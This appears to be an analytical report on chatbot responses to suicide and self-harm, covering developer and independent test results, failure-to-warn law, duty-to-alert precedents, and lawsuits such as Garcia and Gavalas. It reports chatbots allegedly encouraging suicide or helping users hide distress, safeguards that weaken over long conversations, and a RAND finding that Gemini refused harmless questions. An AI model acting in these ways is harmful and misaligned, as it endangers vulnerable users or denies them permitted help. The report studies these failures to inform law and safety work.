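In tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about six times as many unacceptable replies as GPT-5.4. OpenAI ran its tests on difficult cases without the surrounding safeguards, so users may have noticed less of a difference. In discussing the simulated-user tests, OpenAI stressed continued improvement and didn't mention the drop. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated users, in tests for under-18s and in conversations where no single message revealed the danger. It also found fewer needless refusals. GPT-5.4, the best of the older models, would be a fairer comparison because GPT-5.6 Sol had done worse than it. Developers evidently need to retest fixes for self-harm responses with every new model.

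Anthropic's results show how much a score depends on the type of test. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages involving clear risk. The figure was 86 per cent in longer test conversations and 70 per cent when the model had to continue real conversations that had already gone wrong. The older Opus 4.1 scored 36 per cent on this last test, which is probably the closest to the situations in the lawsuits. Both models are now out of date.

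In the system card for Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic also disclosed some regressions in how the model responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said it had largely dealt with them by changing the system instructions on claude.ai. That protects people who use claude.ai, but another company that builds an app on the model would have to write its own instructions, and may not know that it needs to.

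KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reported in April 2026 that Gemini would direct users to a support hotline when a conversation suggested a crisis. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes training Gemini to encourage people to seek help and not to validate urges to self-harm. It gives no test results, so outsiders have to measure the effects of these changes themselves.

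### Independent tests

The largest recent comparison is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October by Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should contain. The median of 25 models met 71.4 per cent of these criteria, weighted by importance. Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick lowest, at 41.2. Meta made both models and bought almost half of Scale AI in 2025, but favouritism seems unlikely because Meta's models came both first and last.

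The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46 per cent of those for calming a crisis. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. These omissions were less serious than that figure suggests, because 94.5 per cent of the 200 such conversations that the team examined still offered some route to human help. One model returned no text in 7.5 per cent of conversations, and a test that checks only for harmful content would have passed those empty responses.

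Longer replies have more chances to satisfy a checklist, which complicates the ranking. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first with a median of 747 words per reply, against 320 for the typical model, but fell to seventh after a statistical adjustment for length. Replies that long also seem unlikely to be the best way to help someone in crisis.

Most of the multi-turn conversations in DistressBench had just three user messages. Rein and colleagues tried to measure how replies changed from turn to turn, but dropped the analysis because the clinicians' labels agreed barely more than they would by chance. They also had testers try to provoke failures in one small Google model over 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. Eighteen of these conversations contained at least one violation. This supports the worry about long conversations but doesn't show how often ordinary ones go wrong. The benchmark is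 in English and assumes American crisis services, and Rein and colleagues don't claim that it predicts real harm.

Many benchmarks also test a model through its developer interface. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) criticises this because companion apps add their own instructions and may aim to keep users engaged. A good score for the underlying model could therefore be weak evidence that an app built on it is safe.

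Researchers have also begun to check whether automated graders agree with clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared the ratings of VERA-MH's automated grader with those of six clinicians from the mental health company Spring Health for 90 simulated conversations. GPT-5.0, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played the same ten users, which reduces the risk that one model's peculiarities shape the result. But ten invented users can't represent the range of people who write to a chatbot about suicide.

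People still often cite two older studies in arguments about chatbots and suicide. McBain and colleagues collected 9,000 chatbot answers with the research institute RAND and found that Gemini often declined even harmless questions, such as requests for basic statistics. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate judged 53 per cent of 1,200 ChatGPT responses harmful. It had written its prompts, which covered self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, to elicit harmful answers, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT gives such answers in ordinary use.

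The Center tested GPT-5 in October 2025 and found 63 harmful answers to 120 prompts, compared with 52 for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Newer models have replaced all the models both organisations tested, so the results are a poor guide to today's chatbots. They are still evidence of what users faced in 2025, which matters in the lawsuits.

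### What would show fewer deaths

Better replies are a reasonable goal, but nobody knows how many deaths they prevent. To show that a safeguard saves lives, researchers would have to compare deaths among people who had it with deaths among similar people who did not. The evidence would be most convincing if they assigned the safeguard at random.

At the general American suicide rate, a trial would need to follow more than ten million people in each group for a year to detect a 10 per cent reduction in suicides. ChatGPT is one of the few products large enough for such a trial. Withholding a promising safeguard for a year would be hard to justify, but companies often release features in stages, and they could choose at random who gets a feature first. If OpenAI did this with all its American users for four weeks, it could detect a fall in suicides of about a fifth, which is far more than anyone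 should expect. A study limited to people who had already shown signs of risk would need fewer participants, because the suicide rate among them would be higher.

No company has published such a study, partly because developers rarely learn that a user has died and often change several things at once. OpenAI introduced routing, parental controls and a retrained model within about a week in the autumn of 2025, so even a clear fall in deaths would not have shown which of them worked. National suicide statistics can't show whether the changes worked, because many other factors affect suicide rates. Companies may also fear that a study finding no benefit, or a harmful effect, would be shown to a jury.

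Smaller studies could still measure outcomes more closely tied to harm than the quality of a reply. A developer could randomly vary how ChatGPT presents a crisis line and count how many people contact it, or ask consenting users about suicidal thoughts some weeks later. These measures are imperfect, since a person may call a crisis line and still die, or recover without calling anyone.

Outside researchers would need dated records of each model and safeguard, the number of users exposed to each, and failure rates with their denominators. They would also need a random sample of conversations with identifying details removed, including some that no classifier flagged. Public collections of conversations can partly substitute for this data. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from one such collection, WildChat, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when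 it used its own recent data. But people who agreed to publish their chats probably confided less in them, so WildChat is likely to be least useful for studying self-harm and suicide.

Data on deaths are the hardest to obtain because many accounts contain little more than an email address, which is not enough to find someone in a national death register. Researchers could ask a large group of users for permission to link their accounts to health and death records. An independent body could do the matching, so that the company would not learn who had died and the researchers would not see users' names next to their conversations.

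## Warning all users about known risks

Even a repaired chatbot will fail some people, and users can't see the test results, so the developer has to decide when to warn them. A sensible rule is to warn all users if the fault could recur in other accounts and no tested fix is in place. The developer shouldn't wait to learn whether the fault contributed to the death, because the warning is about the fault. If replaying the conversations links the harmful replies to one account's unusual settings, other users don't need a warning.

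Developers may still need to warn users about a fault after fixing it. Someone whose delusion a chatbot reinforced in April may still believe it in June, after the company has restored the older model. If a fault affects minors, parents need a separate message, since many of them never open the app.

### What a family has to prove

Failure-to-warn law varies by state. California's standard jury instructions are the most relevant because most of the cases against OpenAI are in San Francisco. Those instructions can be summarized as four main questions.

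The first question is whether the company knew or could have known of the risk. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), California's Supreme Court let an asbestos manufacturer argue that nobody could have known of the danger when it sold its product. OpenAI would struggle to make that argument about long conversations after August 2025, when OpenAI itself described the weakness. For earlier deaths, plaintiffs could cite the 2024 experiments on many-shot prompts and instruction drift, though neither concerned suicide. In a negligence claim, unlike a strict liability claim, the family must also show that a reasonable company would have given a warning.

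The danger must also be one that ordinary users would not recognize. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a guide from a law firm that defends companies, predicts that some defendants will argue that the risk was obvious, especially where the chatbot said it was not giving medical advice. That argument is reasonable for a wrong answer about tax but weak for long conversations, because a user who has received kind replies and hotline numbers for weeks has good reason to trust the chatbot more.

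Next, the warning must have been missing or inadequate. Arnold & Porter advise that these claims often depend on how visible, timely and frequent a warning was, not just on whether the terms of service contained one. In *Love v. Wolf* (1964), a California appeals court accepted that a drug company could also cancel out its printed warnings by promoting the drug too hard. The state complaints that Bernard and Hendrix analysed accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". A family's lawyers could use the same material to argue that any warning in the small print was worthless.

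The hardest question is usually whether an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a widow argued that Pfizer should have warned that the antidepressant Zoloft carried a risk of suicide. She lost because her husband's doctor had not read the warnings Pfizer already gave, so a stronger warning would not have made a difference. Many states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, but courts applying California law generally have not.

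Parents are better placed than most plaintiffs to show that a warning would have made a difference, because a parent can act on a warning even when the child can't. Megan Garcia, for example, alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI had she known of its dangers. The family of an adult who lived alone would have to show that the adult would have heeded the warning, possibly while in crisis.

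### Risks discovered after release

A company's duty doesn't necessarily end when it supplies the product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts follow, asks whether a reasonable seller would have warned people after the sale. It gives four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
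- It can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about the danger.
- It can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the cost of telling them.

The middle two conditions can be hard for an electric drill maker to meet, because buyers move house and sell their tools. But a chatbot developer can show a message to every account holder at their next login. Sending the message costs almost nothing, although each notice makes users a little less likely to read the next.

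A safety warning that was accurate when written can become wrong as the developer updates the chatbot and collects more evidence about it. For example, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's self-harm tests, so a warning written for the older model would have understated the risk of the newer one. Developers should review every safety warning before each release, just as they rerun their tests.

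Updates may also change the date on which a court judges what the company knew. A plaintiff can argue that a developer supplies the product again with each new version, and so must warn users about every risk it has learned of by then, even if they signed up years earlier. American courts have not settled this for chatbots. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive largely settles it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and if the maker keeps control through updates, courts can consider the product's safety up to the moment that control ends.

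### *Garcia* and the rulings since

Judge Conway's May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is still the most detailed American decision on a chatbot linked to a suicide. Conway treated the app as a product only for Garcia's claims about its design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, that it had no proper way to report problems, and that its characters had human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

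Conway then let the failure-to-warn claim proceed. Character Technologies had objected that Garcia's complaint did not say she habitually read warnings or restricted her son's use of technology, but Conway knew of no authority that required a parent to include this. At trial, the company could still have won by showing that Garcia had ignored a warning or already knew of the risk.

Conway also let claims against Google proceed, partly because Google had allegedly supplied technology and computing power that Character.AI was built on. Companies that sell models to other developers may therefore have to warn those developers, as well as their own users, about a fault.

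Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Arnold & Porter say it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) emphasises that the court rejected a blanket argument that software can't be a product. Chambers' reading is closer to the text of the ruling. But Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. In July 2025 she refused to certify an immediate appeal (George Mason University, 2026), and the parties later settled.

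California has been more cautious. In 2023, the judge overseeing the state's social media cases ruled that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the court did not extend product liability to reach that result. Families could likewise win against OpenAI on negligence claims alone.

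Google is now contesting the same point over Gemini. In a May 2026 motion to dismiss a father's lawsuit over his son's suicide, the company argued that product liability doesn't fit a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*). No ruling has been reported.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection fits social networks well because users write the posts, but it is harder for a chatbot's developer to claim because the developer's own model generates the replies. The developer could argue that the replies derive from other people's writing in the training data, but Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* finds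 that argument difficult to sustain when the text is new. Character Technologies might have had a slightly better argument because users wrote some of its characters.

Courts have had few chances to decide whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. The *Garcia* ruling did not address it, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* noted. OpenAI also left it out of its defence in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests this may be tactical, because a company that relies on Section 230 risks a ruling that chatbot output isn't speech and could lose its free-speech defence too.

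That second defence may be more important. Companies can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents or to warn that it hadn't. But the court also compared aeronautical charts to a compass, which is a product, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too.

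Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. The trial judge in *K.G.M.* avoided that question by separating design from content. On 9 June 2026, the judge rejected Section 230 and free-speech objections and upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw. Meta has said it expects to win on appeal. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot, because the alleged design defect is often a tendency to produce certain words.

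A failure-to-warn claim partly avoids this difficulty. A family can argue that the company should have disclosed what it knew about its safeguards, without asking a court to punish any particular reply. Government-required wording still raises a free-speech question, because the US Supreme Court allows governments to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures more readily than opinions. The warning that safeguards can weaken in long conversations is factual, and a company can test it, but calling a chatbot unsuitable for minors is closer to a judgement.

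### What users are told now

Lawmakers have mostly required notices that a chatbot is an AI. Information about how chatbots fail tends to appear where few users will find it.

| Source | What the reader learns | When or where |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, all users | The chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise | In the conversation |
| California SB 243, known minors | The chatbot is AI; take a break | At least every three hours of continuing use |
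| California SB 243, general statement | Companion chatbots may not suit some minors | In the app or on the site |
| New York companion law | The user is not talking to a human | At the start, then at least every three hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The user is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | By the first interaction |
| ChatGPT's standing notice | ChatGPT can make mistakes | Below the message box |
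| OpenAI's terms in 2025 | Output does not replace professional advice | A linked legal document |
| OpenAI's post of August 2025 | Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Company website |
| OpenAI and Anthropic system cards | Test scores, including some declines | Technical documents |

The three-hour rule applies to long sessions, but the risk that OpenAI described can also build up over months of shorter ones. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might never see the repeated reminder. Even Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day in March 2025, would have seen it only about once a day, and only if he took no long breaks.

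A company that complies with SB 243 can still face a failure-to-warn claim, because the law leaves the company's other legal duties in place. A suit filed against Google on 4 November 2026 alleges both a violation of SB 243 and a failure to warn. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the plaintiff's lawyers, a 13-year-old girl began using Gemini on a school-issued laptop after Gemini simply appeared in Google's search page. If that is accurate, a notice at sign-up or in an app store would not have reached her or her parents. Google would have needed to inform the school, and the school to inform the family.

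The company notices can still have legal value. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters*, a radio host's defamation suit, partly because ChatGPT's disclaimers meant that no reasonable reader would have taken its false statement as fact, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Another AI defamation suit, against Google, survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*). But defamation depends on what a reader would believe. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may stop someone from trusting a claim about a radio host, but it doesn't warn parents that the chatbot's replies about suicide could get worse over time.

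### Two drafts of one warning

Suppose that a developer has confirmed the weakness in long conversations and is still working on a fix. Its lawyers might propose something like this:

> AI can make mistakes. This chatbot is not a substitute for professional care. Please use it responsibly.

A more specific version could read:

> This chatbot's safety protections can weaken in long conversations. If you talk to it about suicide or self-harm, it may direct you to help at first but later give replies that put you in danger. You can't rely on it to keep you safe or to tell anyone that you need help. In the US, you can call or text 988 at any time to reach a trained person.

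The parents' copy would add that a safe answer to a test question does not mean later answers will be safe.

The short draft does little to help the company on the first legal element, since it doesn't mention the risk that the company knows about. The longer draft mentions it, and a lawyer may object that this puts the company's knowledge in writing. OpenAI had already done that in its August 2025 post, so the objection would be weak in its case. The drafts differ even more on whether the risk is obvious. Most users know that AI makes mistakes, but few would guess that a chatbot that gave them a hotline number last month could encourage them to hide their distress today.

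The longer draft would probably be inadequate if it were buried in the terms of service. The developer could instead show it when someone first sets up an account, again when a conversation becomes long, and to parents when they link a teenager's account. The developer should also define "long" if its tests support a definition, because users can't act on the word alone.

The longer, specific draft helps most with causation, at least for parents. Unlike the short draft, it would give a father who thinks of ChatGPT as a study aid a reason to ask what else his son uses it for. If a family sued after receiving the longer draft, the company could fairly say that it had disclosed the risk, though the family could still argue that the chatbot was badly designed.

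A specific warning could suggest to someone looking for harmful information that persistence works, so it should describe the danger without explaining what triggers it. It might also frighten away people the chatbot is helping who have nobody else to talk to. The developer should test the wording with clinicians and with people who have been suicidal before sending it to millions of users.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

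People rarely read legal terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About 98 per cent missed clauses that committed them to sharing data with the National Security Agency and giving up their first-born child as payment.

Warnings that interrupt people at the moment of danger work much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings about unsafe websites. Firefox users clicked past fewer than a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, but Chrome users clicked past 70 per cent of warnings about insecure connections, so design and context matter. Leaving a web page is also easy, whereas a lonely person who closes a chatbot may have no one else to talk to.

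Antidepressant warnings offer a closer comparison. From 2003, the FDA warned that these drugs might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) found that adolescents' use of the drugs fell by about 31 per cent relative to the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, the study's proxy for suicide attempts, rose by about 22 per cent, while suicide deaths did not change. Critics questioned the proxy, and the study could not show that the warnings caused the rise. But it does show that a warning can change behaviour on a large scale, and that people may give up something that was helping them.

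Even less evidence supports the notices that laws now require. In a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people who deliberately seek out a chatbot already know what it is, and that a reminder could deepen the distress of someone who is isolated. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it in a trial. A post for the Uehiro Oxford Institute expresses similar doubt that a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" can overcome people's tendency to treat a chatbot as a person.

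No published experiment appears to have tested whether a risk warning helps someone who is suicidal while using a chatbot. Developers could randomly vary the wording and timing of warnings among users who show no sign of acute risk, then ask consenting users what they understood and whether they contacted anyone. People already in crisis should probably see a short, warm message that helps them reach a person, rather than a paragraph about model reliability. It seems safer to give them the fuller warning earlier, when they are better able to use it.

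### Why a warning cannot replace a fix

A warning depends on the judgement of someone who may be exhausted, 14 years old or convinced that the chatbot is their only friend. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people a week receive a dangerous reply late in a long conversation. If half of them read a warning and a fifth of those act on it, the warning protects 100 people. A change that prevents 60 per cent of the dangerous replies would protect 600, including people who never read the warning.

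American law is broadly consistent with this. Under the *Restatement*, a company that can reasonably design out a danger should do so instead of giving a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. Massachusetts' highest court took the same view in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), a case about a worker injured by a rubbish truck's compactor. California treats defective design and failure to warn as separate claims, so a good warning defeats only the failure-to-warn claim. It could even strengthen the design claim. If OpenAI warned users about long conversations but left a workable limit switched off, a family's lawyers would have proof that the company knew of the danger and chose not to remove it.

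A warning is still worth giving while engineers build the fix, and afterwards if any risk remains. The developer should then update the warning to match the new test results, and remove it once the fault is gone, because people who keep seeing outdated warnings learn to ignore current ones.

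## Whether developers have a duty to warn others about a user at risk

Unlike a general product warning, an alert about a user at risk discloses that user's private messages to someone else. Most American law on when a person must make such a disclosure comes from psychotherapy. The legal duty to protect requires a person to take reasonable steps, which may include a warning, when someone in their care poses a serious danger. No court has yet decided whether a chatbot's developer has this duty.

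### *Tarasoff* and the therapist's duty

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued the university.

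The common law does not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court found an exception in the relationship between therapist and patient. If a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the potential victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

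California's legislature enacted a narrower version of the duty in 1985. A psychotherapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that allow therapists to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four that recognize no such duty.

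### Why the rule does not simply extend to suicide

Tammy Bellah's psychiatrist had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and had written this in his notes. After she died by suicide, her parents sued him, arguing among other things that he should have told them. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to require this. It reasoned that *Tarasoff* required a therapist to break a confidence to protect other people from violent assault. Bellah was a danger only to herself, and telling her parents would have broken her trust in her psychiatrist.

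Under *Bellah*, a professional can have a duty to protect a suicidal person without having a duty to tell the family. The court accepted that a psychiatrist who knows that a patient is likely to attempt suicide may have to take preventive steps, though the parents lost because they had sued too late. CAMFT, an association of Californian family therapists, cites the case when it advises members to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" steps for a suicidal client, but it gives no fixed list of those steps.

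People who are not therapists may have no duty. Kenneth Nally, 24, had been talking to pastors at his church about his depression before he died by suicide in 1979. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. Unlike a hospital, the pastors did not control Nally's surroundings, and the court worried that liability would discourage people from offering counselling. This is probably the Californian precedent that helps a chatbot developer most.

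Thirty years later, in *Regents of University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the same court took a broader view of who can owe a duty to protect. The case arose after a student whom the University of California, Los Angeles, had been treating for delusions attacked a classmate in a chemistry laboratory in 2009. The court held that a university has a special relationship with its students and must use reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence during classes and similar activities. It considered whether one side depends on the other for safety, whether the other controls the means of protection, and whether the relationship has clear limits, so that the duty covers a defined group and not the public at large.

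The 2018 case was about violence between students, so it did not overrule *Nally*. Massachusetts' highest court addressed suicide that same year, in *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology*. It held that a university must take reasonable measures if it actually knows that a student has recently attempted suicide or has stated a plan to do so. If the student refuses care, those measures can include alerting an emergency contact. MIT won because the student had not told its staff of any plan. The ruling doesn't bind California courts, but it comes closer than any California decision to the duty that a grieving family would want a court to impose on OpenAI.

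### What a developer would have to know

Lior argues that courts could extend *Tarasoff*'s reasoning to AI companies, possibly including cases of self-harm. An argument for a duty to send alerts has to establish all of the following:

- The developer knew, or should have known, that the user was in serious danger or posed one.
- Its relationship with the user made it responsible for doing something.
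- An alert would probably have helped.
- The benefit was worth the cost to privacy.

"Knew" can mean several things in a company that handles billions of messages. The user's words may exist only in a log, a classifier may have flagged them, or an employee may have read them and formed a view. The judges in *Tarasoff* disagreed over a similar point. In a separate opinion, Justice Stanley Mosk accepted a duty to warn for a psychiatrist who actually predicts violence, but he objected to making psychiatrists liable for violence they should have predicted but did not, which he said would lead courts into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

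Mosk's objection is at least as strong for suicide. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from half a century and found that standard risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. A chatbot developer may have better evidence than these risk factors, since some users state a plan outright. But its reviewers are usually not clinicians, and they cannot see the person's face or ask a follow-up question.

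In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes a duty that would begin only after an automated system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it. At first, the duty could cover only the most serious and credible threats. Courts would have less to guess about, because they would judge how a company responded to a danger its own staff had seen. But the duty would also give companies a reason to avoid human review. OpenAI's August 2025 post implied that the company did not send self-harm flags to reviewers, and a developer that followed this practice would never acquire the knowledge that triggers the duty.

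Lior raises this objection too and expects courts to reject wilful blindness. There is some reassurance in how large platforms handle child sexual abuse material, since they search for it even though American law only requires them to report apparent material that they find. But their software mostly matches known images, with very few errors, while a search for suicidal intent produces many uncertain cases that somebody has to judge. It would be safer to define the duty so that a company cannot escape it by leaving flags unread. A court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have had someone review a flag that serious, and then what that reviewer would have seen.

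### Whether the relationship creates responsibility

The relationship between a chatbot's developer and a user shares some of the features that mattered in the 2018 UCLA case. A teenager who confides only in a chatbot depends on it, and the developer controls its memory, its safeguards and whether the conversation continues. Both companies and users gain from the relationship. The comparison is weakest on the requirement that the relationship have clear limits. UCLA's duty covered its own students during its own activities, while ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, most of whom the company could not identify by name.

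*Nally* resembles chatbot cases less closely than developers might hope. Nally's pastors counselled him as part of their ministry, and the court noted that legislators had deliberately exempted clergy from licensing rules for counsellors. California's legislators have treated companion chatbots differently. SB 243 requires crisis referrals, which are roughly what the court declined to require of a church. The law makes it harder to argue that a chatbot company has no responsibility towards a suicidal user, but it doesn't establish a duty to tell anyone else, because the referral goes to the user.

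A plaintiff may not need to prove a special relationship. The California Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that the requirement applies to people who fail to protect someone from a danger they did not help to create. Anyone whose own conduct increases a risk has an ordinary duty of care. If a chatbot encouraged a user to hide his distress, his family could sue over the encouragement without comparing the developer to a therapist. The special relationship matters most where the chatbot only failed to respond to signs that the user was at risk.

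### Whether an alert would help

*Tarasoff* suggests that telling the police may not be enough. The therapist warned them about Poddar, orally and in writing, and they let him go. A warning has to reach someone who will take it seriously and can do something about the danger.

The value of a warning about suicide depends largely on what the recipient already knows. Nally's parents knew that he had recently attempted suicide, so they would have learned little from an alert from his pastors. Sophie Rottenberg's mother wrote in her newspaper essay that Sophie had also told her parents she was suicidal, about two months before her death. But her mother says that ChatGPT helped Sophie hide how severe her distress was. An alert could have made that severity clear to her parents and changed what they did, though nobody can say whether it would have saved her.

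A warning can also make things worse. A parent may react with anger, police may arrive at a frightened person's door, and a user who feels betrayed may stop talking to anyone. A legal duty that penalized only failures to warn would push companies to send warnings in doubtful cases, because a needless warning would rarely lead to a lawsuit.

### What an alert would cost in privacy

Therapists owe their patients confidentiality, so complying with *Tarasoff* means breaking one duty to meet another. Lior argues that a duty to protect is easier to justify for AI companies because they work under much weaker confidentiality rules, particularly in the United States. This is true as a matter of law but less convincing as an argument about harm, because disclosing something shameful that a user told a chatbot hurts the user whether or not a statute protected the information.

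Justice William Clark warned in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who could not rely on confidentiality would be harder to treat, and that this could lead to more violence. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws and found that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5 per cent. The effect seems too large to come entirely from patients who avoided therapy or kept quiet in it, since people in treatment commit only a small share of homicides. But the study is a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives overall. Chatbot users can also leave more easily than patients. Someone who fears being reported can switch within minutes to an app with no reviewers, or run a model on a home computer, where nobody can send an alert.

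A duty to warn could also increase surveillance. A therapist's duty covers perhaps a few dozen patients, but a similar duty for ChatGPT could lead OpenAI to analyse everybody's conversations more closely and pass more of them to the police. Lior warns that governments could misuse this information, and that an overbroad duty might violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the state. Lior partly addresses this by suggesting that companies could keep conversations inaccessible to staff unless a classifier flags them. Staff would then be unable to read most users' conversations, but a classifier would still process every conversation.

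Existing privacy law is less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. The main American law on stored communications lets a provider give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death requires disclosure. Canada's private-sector privacy law has a similar exception. Neither exception is limited to violence against others. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a federal judge rejected OpenAI's claim that federal communications privacy law covered a particular user's accounts. That ruling may weaken the privacy argument further, though another court could disagree.

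### *Gavalas v. Google*

Jonathan Gavalas, of Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father filed a complaint in March 2026 that describes a romantic relationship between his son and Google's chatbot Gemini and alleges that Gemini encouraged Gavalas to end his life. He also alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that Google never restricted it, even after his son uploaded a video of himself crying. Google has said that Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times.

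Thirty-eight flags in five weeks is about one a day, but they may not have given ample notice of a self-harm risk. "Sensitive content" is a broad label, and in a romantic role-play some of the flags may have been for sexual material. Google's records would show how many concerned self-harm, how high they scored and whether an employee read any of them. If nobody did, the narrow duty that Lior proposes would never have begun, although Lior uses the case to illustrate why a duty is needed. A duty that also covered flags a reasonable company would have reviewed could apply.

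Even if Google knew enough, it is unclear whom it should have told. Gavalas was an adult, and Lior concedes that in cases of self-harm there is no obvious equivalent of Tatiana Tarasoff's family. Lior suggests that adults could name an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot, which is the idea behind OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature. Without a named contact, Google could have called the police in Florida or searched for relatives, though searching for relatives risks telling the wrong person.

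Without alerting anyone else, Google could have stopped the romantic role-play, moved Gavalas to a more cautious model, or had a trained person read the conversation after the first few serious flags. These resemble the preventive steps expected of a psychiatrist under *Bellah*. The claim that Google should have taken them seems considerably stronger than the claim that it should have alerted someone. The complaint relies on product liability and negligence, so a court could decide the case without ruling on that second claim.

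### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations involving gun violence, and had considered telling the police. According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*, the company decided the account did not meet its threshold for doing so because it had found no sign of planned violence or of a credible, immediate danger to others.

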